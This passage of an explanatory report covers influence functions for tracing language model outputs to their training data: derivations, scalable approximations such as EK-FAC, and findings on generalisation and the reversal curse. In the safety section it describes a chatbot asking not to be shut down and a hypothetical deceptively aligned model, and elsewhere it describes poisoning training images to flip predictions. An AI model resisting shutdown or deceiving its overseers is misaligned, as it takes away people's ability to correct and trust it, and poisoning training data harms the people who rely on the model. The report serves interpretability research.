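# Influence functions: tracing language model outputs back to their training data

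## What is an influence function, and why did AI safety researchers take it up?

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if its training data contained one more or one fewer copy of a particular example. For a language model, it can estimate how adding another copy of a text to the training set would change the model's output. Statisticians developed the idea around 1970 to study how much a single unusual measurement can change an estimate, and machine learning researchers adopted it for neural networks in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and took up the method for safety reasons.

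Influence functions are one method of training data attribution, which means estimating which training examples contributed to a model's behaviour, and by how much. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of training data to credit (single tokens, whole documents, or entire datasets), and how to measure the credit. Alternatives to influence functions differ in how they measure credit. Some average an example's contribution over many subsets of the data, some follow the model through checkpoints saved during training, and some fit a simpler model that predicts the result of training on any given subset using little compute.

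### From retraining to a formula

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss measures how badly the model does on each training example. A language model's loss on a text is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small.

In calculus, the gradient is the list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how fast those slopes change. With only one parameter, both are ordinary numbers. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, and the Hessian measures how sharply the loss rises on either side.

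The direct way to learn what one example contributed is to train the model again without it and compare the two models, which is called leave-one-out retraining. This requires a full training run for every example of interest, so it is infeasible for every text in a language model's corpus. Even a limited check takes a lot of compute. Retraining to validate the attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

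An influence function replaces the retraining with a derivative. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ at parameters $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average of that loss over all $N$ training examples. Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^\star$ that make $J$ as small as possible. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$, and minimise again:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \,\bigl[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \,\bigr]$$

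Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ is equivalent to adding a copy of $z$ to the training set, and setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ is equivalent to removing one. The effect of either change therefore depends on how the minimum moves as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero.

At any minimum the slope is zero, which here means that

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0$$

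for every small $\epsilon$. Differentiate this with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian $H$ of the average loss times the rate at which the parameters move, and the second becomes the gradient of the loss on $z$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$$

The minus sign means the parameters move in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$, as expected when $z$ is given more weight. The inverse Hessian then rescales the step. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the data, so they barely shift. They shift much further in flat directions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points.

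A shift in billions of parameters is not something anyone can read. What people want is the effect on a query, the prompt and completion whose origin they are tracing. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the completion after the prompt. The chain rule multiplies the shift in the parameters by the slope of $f$, and with $\epsilon = 1/N$ the predicted change from adding one copy of $z$ is

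$$\text{influence score of } z = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$$

A score of 1 would mean that the extra copy raises the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. The product of $\nabla f$ and $H^{-1}$ does not depend on $z$, so a researcher can save computation by calculating it once per query and then combining it with the gradient of each candidate example.

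Papers on influence functions use different sign conventions. From here on, this report follows Grosse and colleagues, who use a positive score to mean that adding the example makes the output more likely. Koh and Liang measure the effect on the loss at a test point, so their positive scores mark examples that hurt the prediction, and they flip the sign when they list helpful ones. Deng and colleagues write the formula for removing an example, which reverses the sign again. Many papers also drop the factor $1/N$, which changes the size of every score but not the ranking.

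The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition, and the later methods for large models begin by addressing this problem.

### Four numbers

A small example shows what the formula gets right and wrong. We fit one number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, using half the squared error, $L(z,\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, as the loss. The best fit is the mean, 4. The loss on an example $z$ has slope $\theta - z$ and curvature 1 everywhere, so the Hessian is 1.

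Adding a second 10 gives a predicted rise of 1.5, from 4 to 5.5. The second 10's gradient at the current fit is $4 - 10 = -6$. Multiplying it by the negative inverse Hessian gives 6, and multiplying that by $1/N = 1/4$ gives 1.5. The true mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2, so the fit actually rises by 1.2. If we instead remove the 10 from the original data, the predicted drop is also 1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the fit actually drops by 2.

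Suppose the query is how well the fit matches a new value of 9, scored as minus half the squared error. At $\theta = 4$, this score rises at a rate of 5 per unit increase in the fit. The second 10 raises the fit by a predicted 1.5, so its influence score is $5 \times 1.5 = 7.5$. A second 1 would lower the fit by a predicted 0.75, so its influence score is $5 \times (-0.75) = -3.75$.

The predicted moves of 1.5 and −1.5 are both off because the formula uses the curvature of the original four examples, and adding or removing an example changes that curvature. The exact move, which accounts for the change, is $6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 1/4$ the divisor is 1.25, which turns 1.5 into 1.2; with $\epsilon = -1/4$ it is 0.75, which turns −1.5 into −2. In a dataset of a thousand numbers with the same mean, one example would barely change the curvature. The divisors would be 1.001 and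 0.999, and the prediction would be off by about a tenth of one per cent.

But "many" has to mean many compared with the number of parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the prediction for a removal by multiplying it by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, roughly its own share of the curvature in the directions that matter for it. Here $h$ is 1/4, so the correction changes −1.5 to −2. In ordinary linear regression, the average leverage equals the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so a big dataset doesn't ensure a small error if the model is also big. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression, a simple classifier, with image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting. Uncorrected influence functions typically underestimated the effect. On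 a set of film reviews with 512 features, the two versions agreed when examples far outnumbered features, and the uncorrected one became less accurate as the researchers reduced the number of examples. Leverage also varies between examples, so the error can change their ranking as well as the size of their scores.

### From outliers to neural networks

The formula began in robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are wrong. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, judged it normal for 5 to 10 per cent of the values in a dataset to be wrong, because of copying errors, misplaced decimal points and the like. His central tool, which he traced to his work of 1968, was the influence curve. It is the change in an estimate when a small extra weight at some value $x$ is mixed into the data, divided by that weight, as the weight shrinks to zero. For the mean, the curve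 is $x$ minus the mean, which gives the same 6 for the value 10 in the example above.

That curve is unbounded, so a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount. Hampel illustrated this with a famous set of ten measured differences between two sleeping drugs. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58 with that point and 1.24 without it, while the median of all ten is 1.3. Statisticians had used these data for decades as a textbook example of well-behaved observations. Machine learning researchers usually cite Hampel's later paper, *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), which treats the curve as essentially the first derivative of an estimator.

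While Hampel wanted estimators that no single point could move far, R. Dennis Cook, at the University of Minnesota, wanted to find the points that had already moved an estimate. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured the distance between a regression fitted with a data point and the same regression fitted without it. An exact formula gives the effect of the deletion in linear regression without refitting, using the same correction for leverage that Rubinstein and Hopkins later applied to other models. Cook tried the measure on sixteen years of American employment figures. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, while 1956, the year that fitted worst, had much less influence. A search for large errors can miss an influential point because the point may have pulled the fitted line close to itself.

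*Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) extended the approach to groups of cases, using data from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. The two traditions never merged completely. Cook (1986) granted that the influence curve had helped statisticians design robust estimators but thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnosing a regression.

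Koh and Liang, at Stanford, brought the method to modern machine learning. They showed how to approximate the product with the inverse Hessian without writing out the matrix, and they tested the method's predictions against actual retraining. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images to recognise handwritten digits, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on one misclassified test image, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, the correlation between the two was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. The raw formula badly overestimated the effects for a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, whose loss has a sharp corner where second derivatives fail. Smoothing the corner brought the correlation to 0.95.

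These are good numbers for small models. The neural network had 2,616 parameters, and the "retraining" continued from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch. This makes the new model more likely to end up near the old one, where a local approximation should do well.

The method became popular as much for its applications as for its accuracy figures. In one application, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data so that three of the four left were readmissions. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause wasn't clear from its coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a child. But in the influence scores for one misclassified child, each of the four children in the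 training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang flipped the labels on a tenth of a collection of spam and ordinary emails, then tried to find the mislabelled ones. They ranked the emails by how much training on each one affected the model's loss on that same email. They reasoned that a mislabelled email has little support from the rest of the data, so the model matches its label only because the email was in the training set. Checking emails in that order fixed the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random. Influence functions can also be used to attack a model. By altering one training image too slightly for the eye to notice, Koh and Liang could flip the model's prediction on 57% of the test images they targeted.

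### The safety motive

Grosse and colleagues were worried about how a model arrives at its answers. Suppose a chatbot is told that an experiment is over and asked to consent to a shutdown, and it replies that it would prefer to go on existing. It may be repeating a passage from its training data almost word for word, imitating the many fictional machines that talk this way, or doing something closer to planning, in which it works out what to say in pursuit of an aim. The transcript looks the same in each case, but the implications for safety are very different. The most extreme case they describe is a deceptively aligned model, which gives harmless-looking answers because it knows people expect them, but doesn't share human values. They thought this was very unlikely for the models of 2023, but hard to rule out directly.

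Influential training examples are evidence about which explanation of a model's behaviour is correct. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that if a model answers by splicing together pieces of its training text, the most influential examples for an answer should contain nearly the same thoughts in nearly the same words. Examples that share only a theme with the answer would suggest that the model has learned more general concepts. Stories and descriptions of similar behaviour would suggest imitation. The test is weakest for planning, because no particular kind of training text would indicate it. A researcher can argue for planning only by finding that the other explanations fit badly.

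Grosse and colleagues call this a top-down approach, in contrast to mechanistic interpretability, which works from the bottom up by reverse-engineering the circuits inside a network. Circuit research has found, for instance, induction heads, components that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. It explains such mechanisms in detail, but researchers have mostly done it on small or simplified models, and extending it to explain a plea against shutdown would mean accounting for billions of parameters. Influence functions start from the plea, in a model large enough to produce it, and trace it back to the training data without explaining the mechanism in between. Anthropic expected the two approaches to connect eventually, since influence scores can also be broken down by layer, which can help researchers decide where in the network to look.

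*Training Data Attribution*, a June 2024 report that began as a commission from the Future of Life Foundation, reached a similar view of what the method is for. It considered many possible benefits, from royalties for writers to fact-checking, and concluded that the most promising one for reducing AI risk was better technical safety through interpretability. It also warned that good attribution tools might speed up research on AI capabilities and so add to the large-scale risks. The more recent *Concept Influence*, from the safety research group FAR.AI, asks a narrower and more practical question about which training examples taught a model to write insecure code or behave harmfully.

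## How can influence be computed for a model with billions of parameters?

Large neural networks violate both assumptions of the classical formula, that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. They have so many parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well, and the loss is flat along the directions that connect these settings. The formula needs the inverse of the loss's curvature, which doesn't exist when the curvature in some directions is zero. Developers also stop training early to save compute and avoid overfitting. At the stopping point, the loss may still curve downwards in some directions, and there the formula gives the absurd result that extra weight on a text makes the model worse at predicting it.

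The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters is also too large to store, let alone invert, because it has $10^{18}$ entries.

### Poor agreement with retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how accurate the formula is on networks of increasing size. The first network, trained on measurements of iris flowers, was so small that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the predicted effects and those found by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in every direction, and 0.508 without it. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the worst-predicted test image was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier. Weight decay did not always help. For an 18-layer network on small colour photographs, the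 correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

The worst results came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, where the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But retraining was a poor standard of comparison here, because further training alone can change the loss enough to hide the effect of removing one image. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679.

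*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the discrepancy between influence function estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping, a small positive number added to every curvature value so that the matrix has an inverse, holds the parameters near their trained values |
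| Non-convergence gap | Training had not finished, so further training also improves the fit to all the other examples |
| Linearisation error | The formula extends a slope in a straight line |
| Solver error | Algorithms only approximate the product with the inverse matrix |

The experiments removed one random training example at a time and measured each part on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. In the neural networks, the three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. For the language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

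Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. This difference is easiest to accept for the non-convergence gap, because a document's score should not include the effect of more training on everything else. The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, because whether a model would have behaved the same way had it never seen a document is a question about training from scratch.

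### The proximal Bregman response function

The quantity that influence functions do approximate is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes how the parameters shift when one example gains weight while two penalties hold the model near its current state. One penalty is for changing the model's outputs on the training data, and the other is for changing the parameters themselves. If $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at the end of training, whether or not training had converged, the PBRF is

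$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Bigl[\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 \Bigr]$$

The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. It is the loss on example $i$ at the new outputs minus a linear approximation of that loss made at the old outputs. It is zero when the outputs have not changed and never negative, because the usual losses are convex in the outputs. For a language model, minimising this term amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next words. Both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ is the minimum when $\epsilon = 0$, even if training stopped early.

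Differentiating as in the classical derivation gives almost the same formula:

$$\text{influence score of } z = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is the damping, and $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which combines the slopes of the network's outputs with the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The ordinary Hessian has another part, which comes from the curvature of the network itself and can be negative. That part drops out here because $D_i$ has zero slope at the old outputs. $G$ therefore has no negative curvature, and $G + \lambda I$ has an inverse for any positive $\lambda$. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses, the damped formula is the exact influence for the PBRF, although a derivative only approximates the effect of a whole extra example.

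Using five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared predicted changes in test loss with those from retraining from scratch and those from the PBRF. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF were weaker, with one network at only 0.52, which matters when the scores are used to pick out the top examples. The PBRF has nevertheless become a standard target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, already calls it a "classical approach".

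### Why the curvature matters

Multiplying the two gradients directly avoids the work of handling curvature, but it can misestimate influence, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1), so both parameters matter equally to the output. Two training texts have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). To keep the signs simple, we take all of these as gradients of log-probability, and we ignore the factor $1/N$.

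The plain product gives the first text a score of 10 and the second a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature first gives 0.1 and 1, which reverses the order. The first text pushes hard on a parameter that the rest of the training data tightly constrains, so the text barely changes the model.

Damping weakens this correction. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. The average here is 50.5, so the damping is 5.05, and the scores become 10/105.05 = 0.095 and 1/6.05 = 0.165. The second text still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold. The ranking can also depend on the damping, since the two texts tie at a damping of 10 and the first scores higher again above that.

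### Approximating the inverse

To approximate the product of the inverse matrix with a query's gradient $v$, Koh and Liang used an algorithm called LiSSA, which builds it up by repetition. It starts from $r_0 = v$ and computes

$$r_j = v + \bigl(I - \alpha(G+\lambda I)\bigr)\, r_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ is close to the product. Each step multiplies a vector by the curvature matrix, which costs at least as much as computing a gradient.

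The estimate converges more slowly in flat directions than in steep ones. In the two-parameter example without damping, a step size of 0.01 gives the correct value in the steep direction immediately, but the estimate in the flat direction takes about 460 steps to come within 1%. Neural networks often need thousands of steps, and the whole process has to be repeated for each new query. Stopping too soon underestimates the result in flat directions, much as extra damping would.

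Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a compact approximation to $G$ that a researcher fits once per model and reuses for every query. EK-FAC builds on K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

Both methods begin by treating the layers as independent, which leaves one block of $G$ for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a million rows and a million columns, or $10^{12}$ entries.

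For a single token (a word or part of a word), the slope for the weight between one input and one output of a layer is the input's activation multiplied by the slope at the output. Each entry in the layer's block is the average product of two such slopes. If activations and output slopes were statistically independent, each entry would equal the average product of two activations multiplied by the average product of two output slopes. K-FAC assumes this independence. It puts the activation averages in a matrix $A$ and the output-slope averages in a matrix $S$, then approximates the block by their Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, a large matrix that contains every entry of $A$ multiplied by every entry of $S$. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is the Kronecker product of the inverses of $A$ and $S$, so K-FAC only has to invert the two small matrices.

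EK-FAC then finds the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. Together they define a million directions, each with its own curvature, called an eigenvalue. In K-FAC, each curvature is an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$. EK-FAC instead measures each curvature directly, as the average squared gradient along that direction. The fitting uses next words sampled from the model's own predictions instead of the real ones, because the average squared gradient matches $G$ only with sampled words. To apply the damped inverse, the method rotates the query's gradient into the new directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates the result back.

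Measuring the curvatures again is especially useful for language models. A layer applies the same weights at every token, so its gradient is a sum over the whole text. If the $T$ tokens in a text contributed independently, the curvature would be $T$ times that of a single token, and if they all contributed identically, it would be $T^2$ times. Grosse and colleagues expected the scaling to vary by direction, since grammatical roles change from word to word while a topic persists for a whole passage. They fitted $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then measured the curvatures using gradients summed over all the tokens in each text.

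For the layer with a million weights, EK-FAC stores two eigenvector matrices and one curvature per weight, or about 3 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 12 megabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for the full block. This is still three times the size of the layer, and for the 52-billion-parameter model the team had to split $A$ and $S$ into smaller blocks to save memory. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed.

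### Searching the training data

Once the inverse takes little compute, most of the computation goes into the gradients of the candidate texts. Computing them for an entire pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive search would repeat this for every query.

Grosse and colleagues first tried to narrow the search with TF-IDF, a family of text-search formulas that rank documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. Using a variant of the BM25 formula, they kept the top 10,000 sequences for each query and computed influence scores only for those. This saves compute but biases the results, because a text that influenced the model through its ideas but shares few words with the query is filtered out before it can be scored. The filter may also be the reason when two queries have different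 influential texts.

Their alternative, query batching, computes each training text's gradient only once, because it is the same for every query. They compared each gradient with many queries and then discarded it. This required holding all the curvature-corrected query gradients in memory, so they compressed each one into a matrix of rank 32. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The compression barely changed the scores and let them hold hundreds of queries at once.

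They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million unfiltered sequences would find as many highly influential ones as the filter did. In most of their later experiments, they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed texts with higher scores than any they reported.

### What the 2023 validation tested

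To check their approximations, Grosse and colleagues computed the PBRF by direct optimisation for small networks trained on tables of numbers, pictures of digits and clothing, and colour photographs. They correlated the results with the influence scores of 500 random training points and averaged the correlations over ten repetitions with different test examples. They then ran a similar test on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries, including the shutdown conversation. For that model they could only approximate the PBRF, by running many optimisation steps.

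On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA agreed with the PBRF better than the plain product of gradients did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster over several queries, even counting the time to fit it. For the language model, the texts that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those that the plain product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to it.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF, at least up to 810 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict what would happen if someone retrained the model. They also expected the method to miss some kinds of learning altogether. The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, so it cannot represent changes that need several layers to develop together, such as the formation of induction heads.

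### Later routes

One later approach compresses the training gradients as well, so that a whole corpus fits in a searchable index. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It projects every gradient onto far fewer dimensions, corrects for curvature, and scales the results to equal length so that texts with large gradients do not dominate. It then compares each query with every candidate, without a word filter. They applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. LoGra, from Choe and colleagues, compresses the activations and output slopes separately before multiplying them. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that such compression would work, because correcting for curvature makes most directions about equally important.

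Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate influence without the inverse matrix. They randomly vary the parameters near their trained values and record the loss on each training text and each query. If two losses tend to rise and fall together, training on one text should lower the loss on the other, so the covariance between the losses measures influence. On small image classifiers, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took five times as long. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models tested, but retraining those models to check its accuracy would have taken too much compute. On a 14-million-parameter language model, which was small enough to retrain, it predicted the results less accurately than EK-FAC.

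A third approach differentiates through the training run itself. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards from the query through every training step, adding up how a slightly different weight on each example would have changed the final output. This gives the exact derivative for one run, with its starting parameters and data order fixed. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter language model, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, though accuracy fell as they removed more. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as the training run, and the method works only if small changes in the data weights have smooth effects, which many standard training recipes do not guarantee. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) handles many queries together to reduce this computation.

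Methods of this kind that need less compute approximate the path of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of error in these methods in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. The largest avoidable error came from using formulas for plain gradient descent, when most modern models train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's steps according to past gradients. Correcting for this raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 in one test on GPT-2, a small language model. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps after an example, so the texts a model sees early in a long run are the hardest to score accurately.

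## What has the method shown about how language models generalise?

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study what kinds of training text influence different kinds of output. They studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Some queries were statements of fact, such as one about what water is made of. Many others were answers in which an AI assistant solved word problems, joked about politics or talked like a dangerous machine.

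The assistant was a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four models studied, and calculating influence for it would have taken too much compute. The scores therefore show which pretraining texts make an answer more likely in a smaller model without fine-tuning. They don't show why the assistant gave that answer rather than another. They also leave out the attention layers and any text outside the sample the team scanned.

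The published examples went through some selection too. Some texts scored high because of a handful of tokens, and these texts often looked irrelevant to the query. To measure how concentrated a text's influence was, the team divided the square root of the summed squares of its token scores by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if a single token carries all the influence, 0.71 if two share it equally, and 0.58 if three do. The team marked texts above two thirds as spurious, without knowing whether the high influence scores were errors or real effects, and usually displayed the highest-ranked text that remained. In a few cases they chose a more interesting one further down the list. As a partial check, crowdworkers read the top texts for seven queries and judged most of them relevant.

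### Many texts with small effects

Influence was concentrated in a small share of the training sequences, but less than if the model had recited its training data, in which case one or two texts should account for most of an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the score makes texts rarer by about the same factor. Very high scores are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve.

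Even the most influential training texts had small effects. A text with a score of 1 multiplies a completion's probability by $e$, while one with a score of 0.1 raises it by about 11%. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-parameter model, and no text scored above 1 for any of the eight queries the team plotted. The log-probability of a typical answer is far below −1, so a single text can account for only a small part of it.

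Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence, or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, from the training data. To check that their method could detect copying, they ran it on six famous passages, and each time the highest-scoring texts contained the exact passage. The best match for a passage of the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the best match for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009 even though it quoted the line in full, presumably because the corpus contains so many copies that one more makes little difference. A low score is therefore weak evidence against memorisation unless someone also reads the texts.

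### More abstract matches in larger models

The kind of text that ranked highest changed with model size. When the query was the assistant's refusal to consent to a shutdown, the top 20 texts for the smallest model all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was a report on Israeli coalition politics that included the claim that a government had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, tells the departing crew that it enjoys working with them and asks why they can't stay. The next text, about a man dying of thirst in a desert, contains no AI but shares the theme of survival.

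Other queries showed the same change with model size. For a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, one of the smallest model's top texts was a legal document about the clips that secure an elevator. The largest model's second-ranked text was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of four girls. For a search algorithm with its variable names replaced by single letters, the smallest model's top text repeated those letters, while the largest model's third-ranked text was a working version of the algorithm in another programming language. The difference was smaller for simple facts, where even the smallest model's top texts often contained the information needed.

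The team also tested whether English training texts influence a model's responses in other languages. For each model, they took the ten English texts with the most influence on the shutdown query and the ten with the most influence on a query about water. They translated both queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English texts again. The texts had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, and their influence grew with model size. The team had less room to pick attractive examples because they chose the texts before translating the queries, but the test covers only two queries.

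### Layers and tokens

EK-FAC treats a network's layers as independent, so each influence score is a sum with one term per layer. Grosse and colleagues averaged these terms over 25,000 high-scoring pairs of queries and texts in the largest model, and found that influence was spread almost evenly across the layers.

For individual queries, influence was concentrated in particular layers. It was mostly in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, code, translation and role-playing. When the team counted only the middle third of the layers for the query about how economists measure inflation, the most influential text covered trade deficits, consumer confidence and other economic indicators, but never mentioned the Consumer Price Index, which was the answer. The most influential texts for the lower and upper thirds both contained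 the answer's exact words. Many earlier studies had saved compute by scoring only the last layer, and these results suggest that they missed the more abstract matches.

Researchers can also split a score among the tokens of a training text to help locate the relevant passage in a long document. These token scores are harder to interpret because the gradient at one token depends on the words before it and the predictions after it. A high score on a comma, for example, may reflect information that the network has gathered there from elsewhere. The team could not learn much from whether a particular token's score was positive or negative.

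### Word order and the reversal curse

The team noticed that the office always came before the name in the most influential training texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington". They tested this with invented facts, using the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". They wrote various training sentences and computed the influence each would have, without training on any of them.

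Rewording the sentence made little difference to its influence score as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first greatly reduced the score. The reversed sentence kept some influence, but deleting the words about the presidency didn't change its score, so the remaining influence came from the name itself and not from the fact that Pfaff was president.

Translation showed the same pattern. For an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 texts also put the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order in these texts cut their influence at least tenfold, but in the example they show, the score falls from 0.116 to 0.030, which is about fourfold. The Mandarin text alone scores 0.020. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, so the part of the influence that depends on the pairing falls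 nearly tenfold.

One proposed explanation for why word order matters is that a language model's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers predict the next word. Learning from a training text that puts George Washington first changes how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers predict the words about the presidency. To answer a query that puts the presidency first, the model must instead represent the presidency in the lower layers and predict Washington in the upper ones. Since the layers have separate weights, learning in one place does not directly carry over to the other.

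The team warned that this might be a limit of influence functions rather than of the models, since real training might connect the two directions in ways that a local approximation misses.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on a fact in one order could recall it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on short statements about invented celebrities. When the statements put the description first, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but it gave the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the statements put the name first, the model gave the description from the name 50.0% of the time and the name from the description 0.0% of the time. In that last case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Paraphrases, larger models and more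 data did not help, although a model could reverse a statement that appeared in its prompt.

Influence functions and direct training both showed the word-order effect, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the approximation. Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the effect in GPT-4, which could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

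Later work traced much of the problem to the way models learn to predict text. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama, which reads only from left to right, scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute. Golovneva and colleagues argued that a bigger corpus would not be enough, because most facts are too rare to appear in both orders. These results fit the mechanism Grosse and colleagues proposed, but they don't test its claim about upper and lower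 layers.

### Imitation or planning?

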